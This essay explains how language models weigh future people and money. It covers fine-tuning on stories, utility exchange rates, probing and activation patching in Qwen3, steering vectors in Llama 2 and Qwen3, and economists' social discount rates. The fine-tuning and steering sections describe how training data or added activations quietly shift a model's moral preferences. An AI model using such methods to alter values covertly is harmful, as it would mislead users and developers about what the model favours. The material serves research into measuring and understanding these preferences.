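These percentages are weak evidence about time preference, even though they look like heavy discounting. Several of the 16 questions concern other matters, such as whether long-term forecasts are reliable or whether longtermist policies are democratic. Someone who gives future people full weight could take the present-focused side on both. The charities also differ in the strength of their evidence, not only in when their benefits arrive. The bednet description refers to independent evaluations and gives a cost of several thousand dollars per child saved, while in the pathogen description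 the benefit depends on whether dangerous pathogens emerge. A donor with no time preference could easily choose the bednets. That donor could also choose the pathogen charity only to protect people alive today, who might catch the disease in ten years.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 6,000 short stories. In half of them, one character defends a future-focused position, and in the other half, a present-focused one. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, linked the character to an elite or a non-elite university. Earlier experiments in the paper had shown that models take on more traits from characters who resemble the AI assistant, and that elite universities increase this effect. The three training sets differed only in the names of the universities.

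| Training | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, open questions | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The figures give the share of future-focused answers or the probability of choosing the future-focused charity. Swapping only the universities raised GPT-4.1's share of future-focused answers to the open questions from 21.1% to 54.8%. Kimi-K2.6's scores rose when elite characters favoured the future, but were no lower than with random universities when elite characters favoured the present.

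Under random assignment, the stories gave both positions equal space, but GPT-4.1's probability of recommending the future-focused charity rose from 16.3% to 69.2%. Its share of future-focused answers to the open questions barely changed. Because the fine-tuned model almost always took a side, while the original often gave mixed answers, its share of present-focused answers must have grown. The same training therefore made GPT-4.1 more likely to argue for the present and far more likely to recommend giving to the future, so a model's moral verdict about future people can be a poor guide to the advice it will give a donor. *Story Imprinting* reports that neutral stories also shifted choices in other experiments, which suggests that some of the change did not come from the arguments.

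### Exchange rates between lives

Measuring the discounting of future lives directly would mean estimating how many lives at one date a model treats as equal to a given number at another. Mazeika and colleagues developed a method that could do this, but they used it to compare lives in different countries. Their test of delay, the $1,000 experiment, covered only money.

Their method repeatedly asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, where each state describes some quantity of a good, such as a number of lives saved in Japan. They assign each state an average utility and a spread, chosen so that the overlap between two states reproduces how often the model picks each one. They then fit a curve for each good X:

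U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The slope a_X shows how strongly the model responds to larger numbers, and b_X shifts the whole curve up or down. The exchange rate between two goods comes from the quantities of each that have the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan.

To apply this to time, an experimenter can treat lives saved now and lives saved in t years as two goods. The number of later lives N_t that equals 100 lives now satisfies

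a_t ln N_t + b_t = a_0 ln 100 + b_0.

If both curves have the same slope a, the ratio 100/N_t is the same whatever number replaces 100, and the discount function is

D(t) = e^((b_t − b_0)/a).

If the slopes differ, the weight for each date depends on the number of lives. Suppose a_0 = 1 and b_0 = 0 for lives now, and a_25 = 0.8 and b_25 = 0.5 for lives in 25 years. Then 100 lives now equal about 169 later, a ratio of 1.7, but 10,000 lives now equal about 53,500 later, a ratio of 5.4.

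Dividing by the slope can also turn a small preference into a large exchange rate. With a slope of 1, a gap of 0.46 between the two curves gives a ratio of 1.6. With a slope of 0.2, the same gap gives a ratio of ten, because the model's preferences hardly change with the number of lives and it takes ten times as many to close the gap. Before concluding that a model values later lives a tenth as much as earlier ones, an experimenter should check that it clearly prefers saving 200 people to saving 100 at the same date.

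The method drew strong criticism in online discussions. One critic reran the published code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and argued that the prompt has the models judge which piece of news is better rather than choose whom to save. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria is partly bad, because malaria is rare there and the case may point to an outbreak. When the critic rewrote each option to state who would live and who would die, the differences between nationalities and religions became much smaller.

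Dates make this problem worse. News that doctors will save 100 people from a terminal illness 500 years from now also implies that humanity will survive until then, which is good, and that nobody will have cured the illness, which is bad. A model's response could reflect either implication rather than the value it places on those 100 people.

A model's valuation of a group can depend as much on the group's label as on who is in it. In a later test with a similar method, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" below almost all of them, though both terms describe the same people. A question about "future generations" could produce a different exchange rate from one about "hypothetical future people", so it is safer to describe them only by the date when they will live.

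Another critic doubted that an exchange rate from such prompts would predict what GPT-4o would recommend about a military conflict, a charity or workplace safety. The study's first author replied that the values were stable across several phrasings, but agreed that models don't have a single utility function for all contexts. He also wrote that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1". He did not claim that the bias disappears in reasoning models, though some readers took him to mean that.

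Reasoning will not necessarily bring the exchange rate between dates closer to one as well. It may reveal that nationality is irrelevant to the value of a life, but it can also identify real reasons to give a later rescue less weight, such as the chance that medicine will improve or that the programme will fail. An experimenter should therefore measure the rate with and without a chain of thought, and rule out those reasons in the prompt.

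### A test with dated lives

Suppose programme A prevents the deaths of 100 people this year, and programme B prevents the deaths of N people 25, 100 or 500 years from now. The prompt should say that both programmes are certain to work, that only one can go ahead, and that the people the other would have saved will die. Everyone at risk is 30 years old and, if saved, will live another 50 healthy years. The programmes cost the same, and nobody can invest the money for later use.

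The prompt should also state that neither programme changes who is born or how many people are born. Otherwise, a model might favour the early programme because the people it saves could have many descendants over 500 years, and this judgement about population size would look like time preference.

For each delay, the experimenter varies N, swaps the order of the programmes, and finds the value at which the model is indifferent. Four simple choosers would give these results:

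| Chooser | N in 25 years | N in 100 years | N in 500 years | N in year 125 against 100 in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential, 1% a year | 128 | 270 | 14,500 | 128 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.0113 per year | 128 | 213 | 665 | 113 |
| One-off penalty, β = 0.78 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 100 |

The 25-year question separates only the chooser with no discounting from the other three. At 100 years, an order effect could easily hide the difference between 213 and 270. The 500-year question separates the choosers much more clearly, and the last column adds a check by delaying both programmes by a century. The exponential chooser asks for 28% more lives with or without that added delay, while the hyperbolic chooser's premium falls to 13% and the one-off penalty disappears.

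The 500-year delay is also the best test for very low rates. At 0.1% a year, N, the number of later lives that matches 100 lives today, is 103 after 25 years and 165 after 500. But if the experimenter offers at most a million later lives, the 500-year question can't measure an exponential rate above about 1.9% a year. The median 25-year answer in the survey by Cropper and colleagues implies a rate of 7.4%. At that rate, matching 100 lives today would take about 4 × 10^17 people in 500 years, far more than have ever lived. A model that never switches to the later lives at 500 years may just discount steeply, and its 25-year answers will show whether it does.

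A second version should replace benefits with harms. One policy causes 100 deaths this year, the other causes N deaths later, and one must go ahead. A consistent discounter has the same indifference point at each delay as in the first version, but now chooses the later option when N is below that point. This version can identify a model that just picks whichever option says "this year". Such a model would save 100 people now over 110 in 25 years, which looks like discounting. But it would also choose 100 deaths now over 90 in 25 years, which a model that discounts later deaths would not do.

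The prompt should offer separate answers for "equally good" and "I won't rank these", because refusing to compare lives is different from giving them equal weight. A model with no time preference should call the programmes equally good when N is 100, choose the earlier one when N is 90, and choose the later one when N is 110. A model that calls them equally good at both 100 and 10,000 is ignoring the numbers. If a model declines to rank the programmes, the experimenter can ask it to choose between saving 100 people and saving 200 other people this year. If it declines again, it refuses to trade lives at all, but if it chooses the 200, it refuses only comparisons across time.

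If the prompt allows only A or B, a model that would otherwise refuse may always pick the option in the same position. The exchange-rate study's first author interprets this pattern as indifference, since a person who doesn't care might also always tick A. That is plausible when N is 100. If the pattern continues when N is 10,000, there is no discount rate to calculate. There is also none to calculate if a model chooses by date alone, as GPT-3.5 did with money, and saves the 100 people now however large N becomes.

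## How time preference is represented in a model and can be shifted

If a model's weights are public, researchers can study how it computes a choice as well as which choice it makes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it has read. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's activations separately. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined most closely, has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and 2,560 activations per token at each layer.

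### Reading the time horizon

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's activations. If it predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, though the model may not use that information.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes to tell short-term answers from long-term ones. The training questions avoided words about time. For example, one asked whether an organization should focus on fighting fires or building its culture. The probes' accuracy rose from about 80% at layer 0 to over 95% around layer 17, and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. The probes also worked on a second set of questions that mentioned dates. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

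Shuffling the labels rules out a probe that has merely memorized noise, but the probe may still be relying on something that correlates with a long horizon, such as abstract wording. Its 80% accuracy at the first layer suggests that vocabulary alone reveals much of the answer. The test set had 120 examples, so 99.2% accuracy means one error and 95% means six, which makes the ranking of the layers less certain than the percentages suggest.

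### Which layers affect the choice

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, such as an investment question with an eight-month horizon and the same question with no horizon. They then copy one component's activations from the first run into the second and measure how far the answer moves toward the first run's answer. A score of 1 means the component accounts for the whole difference.

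Across 71 pairs of prompts, the researchers replaced activations from one prompt with those from the other. Replacing the activations of the attention part of layer 24 had the largest effect, with a score of about 0.56. The attention part of layer 21 and the MLPs of layers 31 and 35 came next, with roughly half that effect.

Probing, patching and two gradient-based estimates of patching's effects all pointed to layers 17 to 35. That range covers more than half of the model, so it is more informative that the attention part of layer 24 stood out in every method except probing. It also stood out in a separate test in which the model only had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term.

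These layers also carry information unrelated to time. A probe in the same region detected with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake. Some of the components may also process the stated deadline rather than the preference. When neither prompt gave a horizon, patching the MLPs had little effect and patching the attention parts of layers 21 and 22 had the largest, although this test used only ten pairs of prompts.

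Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The attention effect always peaked about 60% to 70% of the way through the model, but its peak value fell from about 0.9 in the smallest models to between 0.2 and 0.3 in the largest. If this trend continues, a much larger model is unlikely to have a single layer that determines the choice.

### From a horizon to a choice

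Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied how the model represents time horizons by giving it 4,588 investment prompts, some with horizons from one second to five centuries and others with no horizon. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Along the main direction, the prompts were ordered from seconds to centuries.

That direction kept changing while the model processed the prompt. The short horizons lay at one end at one token and at the opposite end at a later token. The arrangement settled at the marker that closes the user's turn. There, prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices still overlapped, but three tokens later, at the word that labels the assistant's turn, they formed two separate groups. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that, over these few tokens, attention turns the horizon into a choice.

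This is plausible, but overlap in a principal component plot doesn't show that the model hasn't chosen yet. On the questions without time words, the same analysis failed to separate short-term from long-term answers, though a probe could distinguish them almost perfectly. The choice may already be present at the closing marker, in a direction the plot misses. By the end of the turn change, the two groups are also separate at layer 0, well before the layers that patching identified. Part of the separation may therefore come from prompt differences that predict the choice. Training a probe to predict the choice at each of the four tokens, then patching each token separately, would be a better test.

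The model's orderly representation of time did not produce sensible choices. When it had a two-year deadline, it picked whichever option came first.

### Changing the preference with a vector

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built one for "myopic reward", the tendency to take a smaller reward sooner. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending with the letter of the impatient answer and once with the letter of the patient one. The vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations. Because both runs use the same question, most of what is unrelated to the answer cancels out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction.

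Panickssery and colleagues compared the vector with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the impatient answer on 50 new questions.

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Asks for impatient choices | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Asks for patient choices | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

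Asking the model to be impatient had a larger effect than adding the vector, and doing both had the largest effect. A steering experiment therefore needs a prompt for comparison to show that the vector offers better control.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues took their steering vector from the probe at layer 26 and added it at different layers. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, it multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. At a strength of 20, it multiplied the odds by about 1.7 when added at layer 19 but only 1.3 at layer 26. The best layer for reading the time horizon was therefore a poor place to change the choice. One likely reason is that a vector added at layer 26 comes too late to affect the attention parts of layers 21 and 24.

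The contrast between reading and steering is easy to overstate. Layers 19 to 22 are good for both, since probes there were also more than 95% accurate. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller relative change in later layers. Scaling the vector to the size of the activations at each layer would make the comparison fairer.

The vector also changed open-ended advice. The model wrote about resilience and shared vision when steered towards the long term, and about immediate steps when steered towards the short term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored these answers partly by looking for words associated with urgent triage or systemic redesign. The training examples contained the same contrast, so the scores could reflect a change in style without any change in how the model weighs costs and benefits.

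### Steering choices about money

A question about money is a better test, because the experimenter can calculate how much extra the model requires for waiting. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran this test on Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. They built the vector from 400 questions with short-term and long-term answers, none of them from the money task. At each layer, the vector is

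d = μ_long − μ_short,

where each μ is the model's average activation while it processes answers of that type. They scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −128 and 128, and added it at the end of the prompt and at each token the model then wrote.

In the money task, a user has an offer of one sum now or another sum later and asks which to choose, so the answers are advice. The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ran from an hour to ten years. For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated an indifference multiplier, the ratio of the two sums at which the model is equally likely to recommend either. The model's answers did not always switch cleanly at one ratio, so they averaged the share of "take it now" answers over the whole range of ratios on a logarithmic scale. With ratios from 1 to 100, their formula simplifies to

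m* = 100^A,

where A is that average share. If the model recommends the immediate sum over half of the range, m* is 10.

| Steering at layer 40 | Indifference multiplier | Recommends the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term (−128) | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term (+128) | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The multipliers are geometric means over the 12 delays, so they don't show the large difference between short and long waits. At ten years, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times larger, so its answers don't yield a discount rate. At that delay, the model steered towards the long term had a multiplier of about 1.8, or 6% a year. But the experiment included no ratio between 1.5 and 2, and a switching point anywhere in that gap would mean a rate of roughly 4% to 7%. The landfill's break-even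 rate of 4.7% is within that range, so the model's advice on the landfill is uncertain even under the strongest long-term steering.

These interventions are very large. In a related test, a strength of 128 was 36–63% of the typical size of the activations. Mráz and Shenk therefore repeated the money task with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the real one. With the real vector, the multiplier was 4.6 to 14.5 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering, depending on the layer. With random vectors, the ratio ranged from 0.4 to 1.7, with no consistent direction, so a disturbance of the same size is not enough to produce the effect.

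The control doesn't show that the vector represents time alone. Mráz and Shenk warn that their long-term answers may also be more abstract, more strategic or less urgent. For instance, one example used to test the probes contrasts containing the damage from a system failure with redesigning the system to prevent another. A change of style alone probably doesn't explain the shift in the money task, since both options there are plain sums with dates. Urgency is harder to rule out, because a vector that increases urgency might also make the model recommend taking the money now. A useful control would be a vector built from urgent and non-urgent tasks due on the same date. If it changed the multiplier as much as the original vector did, the effect shouldn't be attributed to time preference.

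Mráz and Shenk also tried the vector on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks for complete travel itineraries. Across 180 requests, moderate long-term steering raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, while short-term steering and the strongest long-term steering lowered it. Even without steering, almost no plan met every requirement, so this is only weak evidence that the vector helps with planning. Mráz and Shenk did not test whether telling the model to think long-term would work as well, an important omission given the Llama 2 results.

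### Risk and time in the same direction

A vector trained on something other than time can also change a model's patience. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, used a probe to find a direction that ordered several models' choices between lotteries from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Steering the models towards risk seeking lowered their implied discount rates, and steering towards risk aversion raised them. They report that the link runs the other way in people, who tend to be more patient when they are more risk-averse, although they describe the coupling in their title as mirroring human biases.

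The result makes sense if the models treat a delayed payment as uncertain. Suppose a chooser has no time preference but thinks there is a 10% chance that a later payment will never arrive. If the chooser is risk-neutral, about $111 later is as good as $100 now. If the chooser is risk-averse and values money by its square root, the later payment has to be about $123. Greater risk aversion raises the apparent discount rate even though the chooser still has no time preference.

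Risk aversion and measured discounting are linked even when the later payment is guaranteed, because the curvature of utility that makes a chooser risk-averse also inflates the measured discount rate of anyone who discounts later welfare. An experimenter who wants to shift only time preference should therefore check that the vector leaves choices between immediate lotteries unchanged. Leng and Nguyen found that the vector only weakly affected how selfishly the models divided money, so it does not alter every economic preference equally.

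Steering models with emotion has given less regular results. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models steered towards sadness were not consistently more willing to wait when the terms for waiting improved, and Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B were less regular than the Llama models. Without that basic response, it is hard to say whether sadness made the models more or less patient.

### Changing the preference with a prompt

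Most users can't edit a model's activations, but they can tell it to think about the future. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues tested this on 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then described eight choices between a sum in one week, which shrank with each question, and 20 cents in four weeks. The model had to reply with only the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment.

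The possible answers correspond to discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the discount factors under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 Mini, both reasoning models, came close to that difference. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o discounted the later payment more when told to be future-oriented. Grok 3 and Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time.

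Mazyaki and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps a model adopt a time orientation. But reasoning may only have helped the models understand the answer format. A patient chooser switches early, so a future-oriented model must give a low number. A model that answers without reasoning could easily associate "future" with a high number, which would explain GPT-4o's reversed result. Llama 2 13B Chat, a much older model with no reasoning mode, followed instructions about patience when the question was a simple choice between A and B. Presenting the eight choices one at a time would show whether the other models really ignore the instruction.

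The two reasoning models also favoured later payments when told they were a finance minister, and sooner payments in a national disaster scenario. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe did not change any model's choices. Ignoring country may be the better default, because it is a poor predictor of one person's patience, although Mazyaki and colleagues count the lack of effect as a failure to personalize.

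When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3 models that they were heroin users in treatment, the Kirby score rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041 per day for the 4B model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 for the 8B model. Both scores rose about 1.6-fold, close to the roughly twofold difference between heroin patients and controls in the human study. But neighbouring levels on the questionnaire differ by a factor of 2.5, so a few changed answers could account for the increases.

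When the models reasoned before answering, the same persona had opposite effects on the two models. The 4B model nearly always took the immediate money. The 8B model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 printed items and explained that delaying gratification could support its recovery. It seems to have drawn on advice written for people in treatment instead of predicting what those people choose. A researcher who used the 8B model to simulate patients would get the opposite of the human study's central finding.

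### Where the preference comes from

The 8B model's answers fit the view that a model's time preference comes from human text, which includes savings advice, complaints about waiting and stories of addiction. The preference could also come from later training, in which developers reward some answers over others. If human raters prefer prudent advice, that training could make a model patient even if the human text did not.

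The language effect that Goli and Singh found gives some support to the first explanation, since probably no one trained GPT-4 to be more patient in German. They estimated an annual discount rate of 172% to 195% in languages like German and 195% to 221% in languages with a special verb form for the future. But that difference is small compared with the gap between GPT-4's rates and people's.

Panickssery and colleagues built steering vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had received no later training, and found that they also worked on the chat version. The base model must already have had a usable distinction between impatient and patient answers. This doesn't show which kind of answer it favoured, because a model could learn the distinction from text and its preference from later training.

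The most direct comparison, between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B in CogBench, is evidence that a model's default time preference comes from training after pretraining. Fine-tuning can shift a model's patience. When Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on impatient answers, the average impatience score of its open-ended replies rose from 1.65 to 3.50 on a ten-point scale.

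The Qwen3 results are less clear. Qwen3-4B and its 2507 instruct version, which had different post-training, both chose the later investment in at least 96% of prompts without a deadline, but behaved very differently with deadlines of one to five years. Post-training evidently changed how the model handles a deadline. The shared default could come from the pretraining text or from what the two versions' post-training has in common, and a comparison with the base model would help distinguish these explanations.

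It seems likely that pretraining text supplies the concept of patience and the characters a model can imitate, and that later training strongly influences the model's default answer. This conclusion depends heavily on one pair of Llama 2 models from 2023.

A stronger test would measure the same model's discount rate after each stage of training, using the same choices and the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. If the default rate comes from pretraining text, the base model should already have roughly the final rate. If it comes from later training, the rate should change sharply at one of the later stages. A base model may imitate whoever seems to be writing, so the experimenter would need to average its results over many framings, such as a bank's leaflet, a diary and a survey form.

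Measurements at each stage would still not show what in the training caused the change. To find out, a developer could train two copies of one base model on examples that differ only in whether the preferred answer is the patient one. A second pair of models could differ only in their pretraining text, such as how much financial advice it contains. If the first pair has very different discount rates and the second pair does not, later training is the main source, at least for models of that size.

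## How economists build a social discount rate

Knowing where a model's discount rate comes from would not show whether the rate is a good one. Governments also have to choose a good rate when they weigh a cost today against a benefit decades away, and many use a social discount rate r, the rate at which a society discounts future consumption. Economists usually state r in real terms, meaning after inflation. They derive it from market interest rates, judgements about welfare, or both.

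### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. In a 1928 paper, the British mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. According to a Cato Institute article on discounting and climate policy, the formula does not appear in that paper, and later economists derived it from his model.

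Suppose an extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to c^(−η), where c is what a person already consumes. Doubling someone's consumption then halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. If consumption grows by g in a year, an extra dollar next year adds (1 + g)^(−η), or roughly 1 − ηg, times as much welfare as one today. Pure time preference reduces its value by about another ρ. A dollar of consumption therefore loses about ρ + ηg of its value each year.

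In the landfill case, consumption growth of 1.4% a year would make the town's residents about twice as rich by year 50. Even with ρ = 0, the $20 million of harm would count as $10 million today if η = 1 and $5 million if η = 2, both more than the $2 million saving.

The same η can also determine how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one today. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both purposes in British policy in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which makes an extra pound worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. A strong dislike of inequality therefore reduces the weight on the future if later people are richer and increases it if they are poorer. For example, if ρ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinks by 1% a year, r is −2%, so a dollar of future consumption counts for more than a dollar today.

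The rule also connects discounting to the return on investment. Tannira and Bettencourt derive it by moving one unit of consumption between two dates. On the best possible path, no such move can raise total welfare, so the return on capital must equal ρ + ηg. If capital earned 5% while ρ + ηg came to 3%, people would gain by saving more. In theory, an economist could start from either side of the equation and get the same answer, but in practice the two sides often differ.

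### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about r concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for aggressive action. In 2007, William Nordhaus used DICE, his model of the climate and economy, to argue for a more moderate policy. He attributed the difference to Stern's low discount rate, not to any disagreement about climate science.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
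|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Loss of value with wealth, η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, g | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| $1 million of damage in 100 years, valued today | $249,000 | $4,700 |
| $20 million of landfill harm in year 50, valued today | $10 million | $1.4 million |

Stern's rate would lead the council to refuse the landfill, and Nordhaus's would lead it to accept.

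Nesje, Drupp and colleagues note in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* that the debate focused mainly on ρ. Yet ρ explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. If Nordhaus had used Stern's ρ and kept his other inputs, his rate would have been 4.1%, and he would have valued the $1 million of damage at about $18,000, still less than a thirteenth of Stern's figure. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about growth and about how much less a dollar is worth to richer people. Two economists who agree that everyone's welfare counts equally can therefore still disagree sharply about climate policy.

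### The chance that nobody is there to benefit

Economists often include something in ρ that isn't a preference at all. Suppose there is a constant chance h each year of a disaster that leaves nobody to benefit from today's policies. This hazard rate gives welfare in year t a weight of e^(−ht), simply because that is the probability that anyone will be there to enjoy it. With the hazard written separately, the Ramsey rule becomes

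r = ρ + h + ηg.

A hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 90.5% chance of surviving a century, so it reduces the weight on welfare in year 100 by less than a tenth. Stern's 0.1% was a hazard of this kind, so his pure time preference was strictly zero. One economist suggested a hazard of 0.2% in a survey, which implies an 18% chance of disaster within a century. A hazard of 1% a year implies a 63% chance.

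That last figure is a problem for the old British discount rate, which included 1% for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom explain that it covered the end of society, the deaths of individuals and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They recommend keeping the 1% but treating it as a premium for economic risk. The average public project brings larger benefits when the economy does well, which is when people need extra money least.

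Each of those risks affects the landfill decision differently. The chance that everyone will have left the town by year 50 is a good reason to discount the leak, but the chance that a particular resident will have died is not, because somebody else will be drinking the water. The town might also find another water supply, but if the engineers allowed for that in their $20 million estimate, adding it to the discount rate would count it twice. Treating a hazard as a fixed part of r also leaves out the main benefit of any policy that would reduce the hazard.

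### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall

Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century. Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty lowers the effective rate for distant outcomes. He argued that a planner should average the weights that the possible rates imply, instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% permanently. The average weight on a benefit 100 years away is then about 0.185, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1.7% a year, compared with the 4% average of the two rates.

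| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 years | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

After a century, almost all of the average comes from the 1% case. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $185,000 today, compared with $20,000 if the rate were known to be 4%. The effective rates in the table are averages over the whole delay. The forward rate, which compares one year with the next, falls faster and is about 1.02% between years 100 and 101.

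The effective rate declines only if the uncertainty persists. If a new coin toss chose between 1% and 7% every year, the effective rate would stay at 3.9% however long the delay. Freeman and Groom looked for persistence in British consumption growth from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and too short-lived to justify much of a decline. Uncertainty about which long-run growth path the country will follow did justify one, but only of 0.75 percentage points in the forward rate over 100 years.

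The result also seems to depend on what the planner averages. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%. The average is about $435, or a return of 6.3% a year, so uncertainty now appears to raise the rate. But if investments earn 7% for a century, people at the end of it will probably be very rich, and the $868 will add far less to their welfare than its size suggests. Accounting for this removes much of the case for a rising rate.

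### A hyperbola from an unknown hazard

The same averaging can produce hyperbolic discounting. In 1998 Peter Sozou considered an agent that doesn't mind waiting but might lose a reward before it arrives. The hazard λ is constant, but the agent doesn't know its value. If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives to time t is

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

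Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general version, in which the beliefs follow a gamma distribution with mean k and shape n:

D(t) = (1 + kt/n)^(−n).

With n = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. As n grows, the agent becomes more certain of the hazard and the curve approaches an exponential.

For an agent like this, each day that the reward survives is evidence that the hazard is low, so by day t its average estimate of the hazard has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2 per day, the agent starts out like the hyperbolic chooser described earlier. It takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but plans to wait for the $110 if the payments are due on days 30 and 31. If both payments are still on offer on day 30, its estimate has fallen to 0.2/7, or about 0.029 per day. The $110 due the next day is then worth about $106.90, so the agent waits as planned.

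This agent has a hyperbolic discount function but is time consistent. It avoids the reversal because it does not restart the function on day 30. In Halevy's terms, it violates both stationarity and time invariance, since its immediate choice today differs from the one it makes a month later.

Hazards are unlikely to explain most of the impatience that psychologists measure, though. The human controls on the Kirby questionnaire had a k of 0.013 per day. If an unknown hazard were the only cause, they would have had to believe that a payment due in 186 days had a 71% chance of never arriving. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals. Distrust of the experimenter could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

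### Market rates or ethical judgements

A 1996 chapter by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguished a prescriptive from a descriptive approach to discounting. Prescriptive economists choose ρ and η on ethical grounds, as Stern did. Descriptive economists start from the returns that people accept in markets. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% to help his model match those returns, not to express a view on how much later people's welfare matters.

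The best argument for using market rates is that the money saved could be invested. If the council opens the landfill and invests the $2 million saving at 5% a year, it will have about $22.9 million in year 50, enough to cover $20 million of harm. Refusing the landfill would leave later residents with less. But this argument holds only if the council keeps the fund for 50 years and money can make up for the harm. If the council uses the saving to cut taxes, the people who drink the contaminated water will have no fund to compensate them.

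The return also has to be available. According to a later IPCC report cited in the Cato Institute article, no safe assets last as long as the effects of climate change. Safe assets come closer to covering 50 years. In June 2026, the Bank of England's figures for inflation-protected government bonds ran to 40 years, with a real yield of 2.0%. At that rate, the council's $2 million would grow to only $5.4 million. A fund would have to take considerable risk to earn the 4.7% a year it needs.

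Descriptive economists must also decide which market rate to use and how to adjust it. The Biden administration and Nordhaus started from the same US Treasury yields but arrived at 2% and 4.5%, respectively. Even a perfectly measured interest rate mostly reflects how people trade off different years of their own lives. Future generations can't take part in today's markets, and poor people barely do because they have little to save. The Cato article argues that including future generations would lower the rate and including the poor would raise it, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

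The objection to prescriptive economists is that they substitute their own ethics for the public's. Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". An elected government can reasonably ask why it should accept one economist's value of η. But using an interest rate instead is also an ethical choice, because it applies the rate to people who had no part in setting it.

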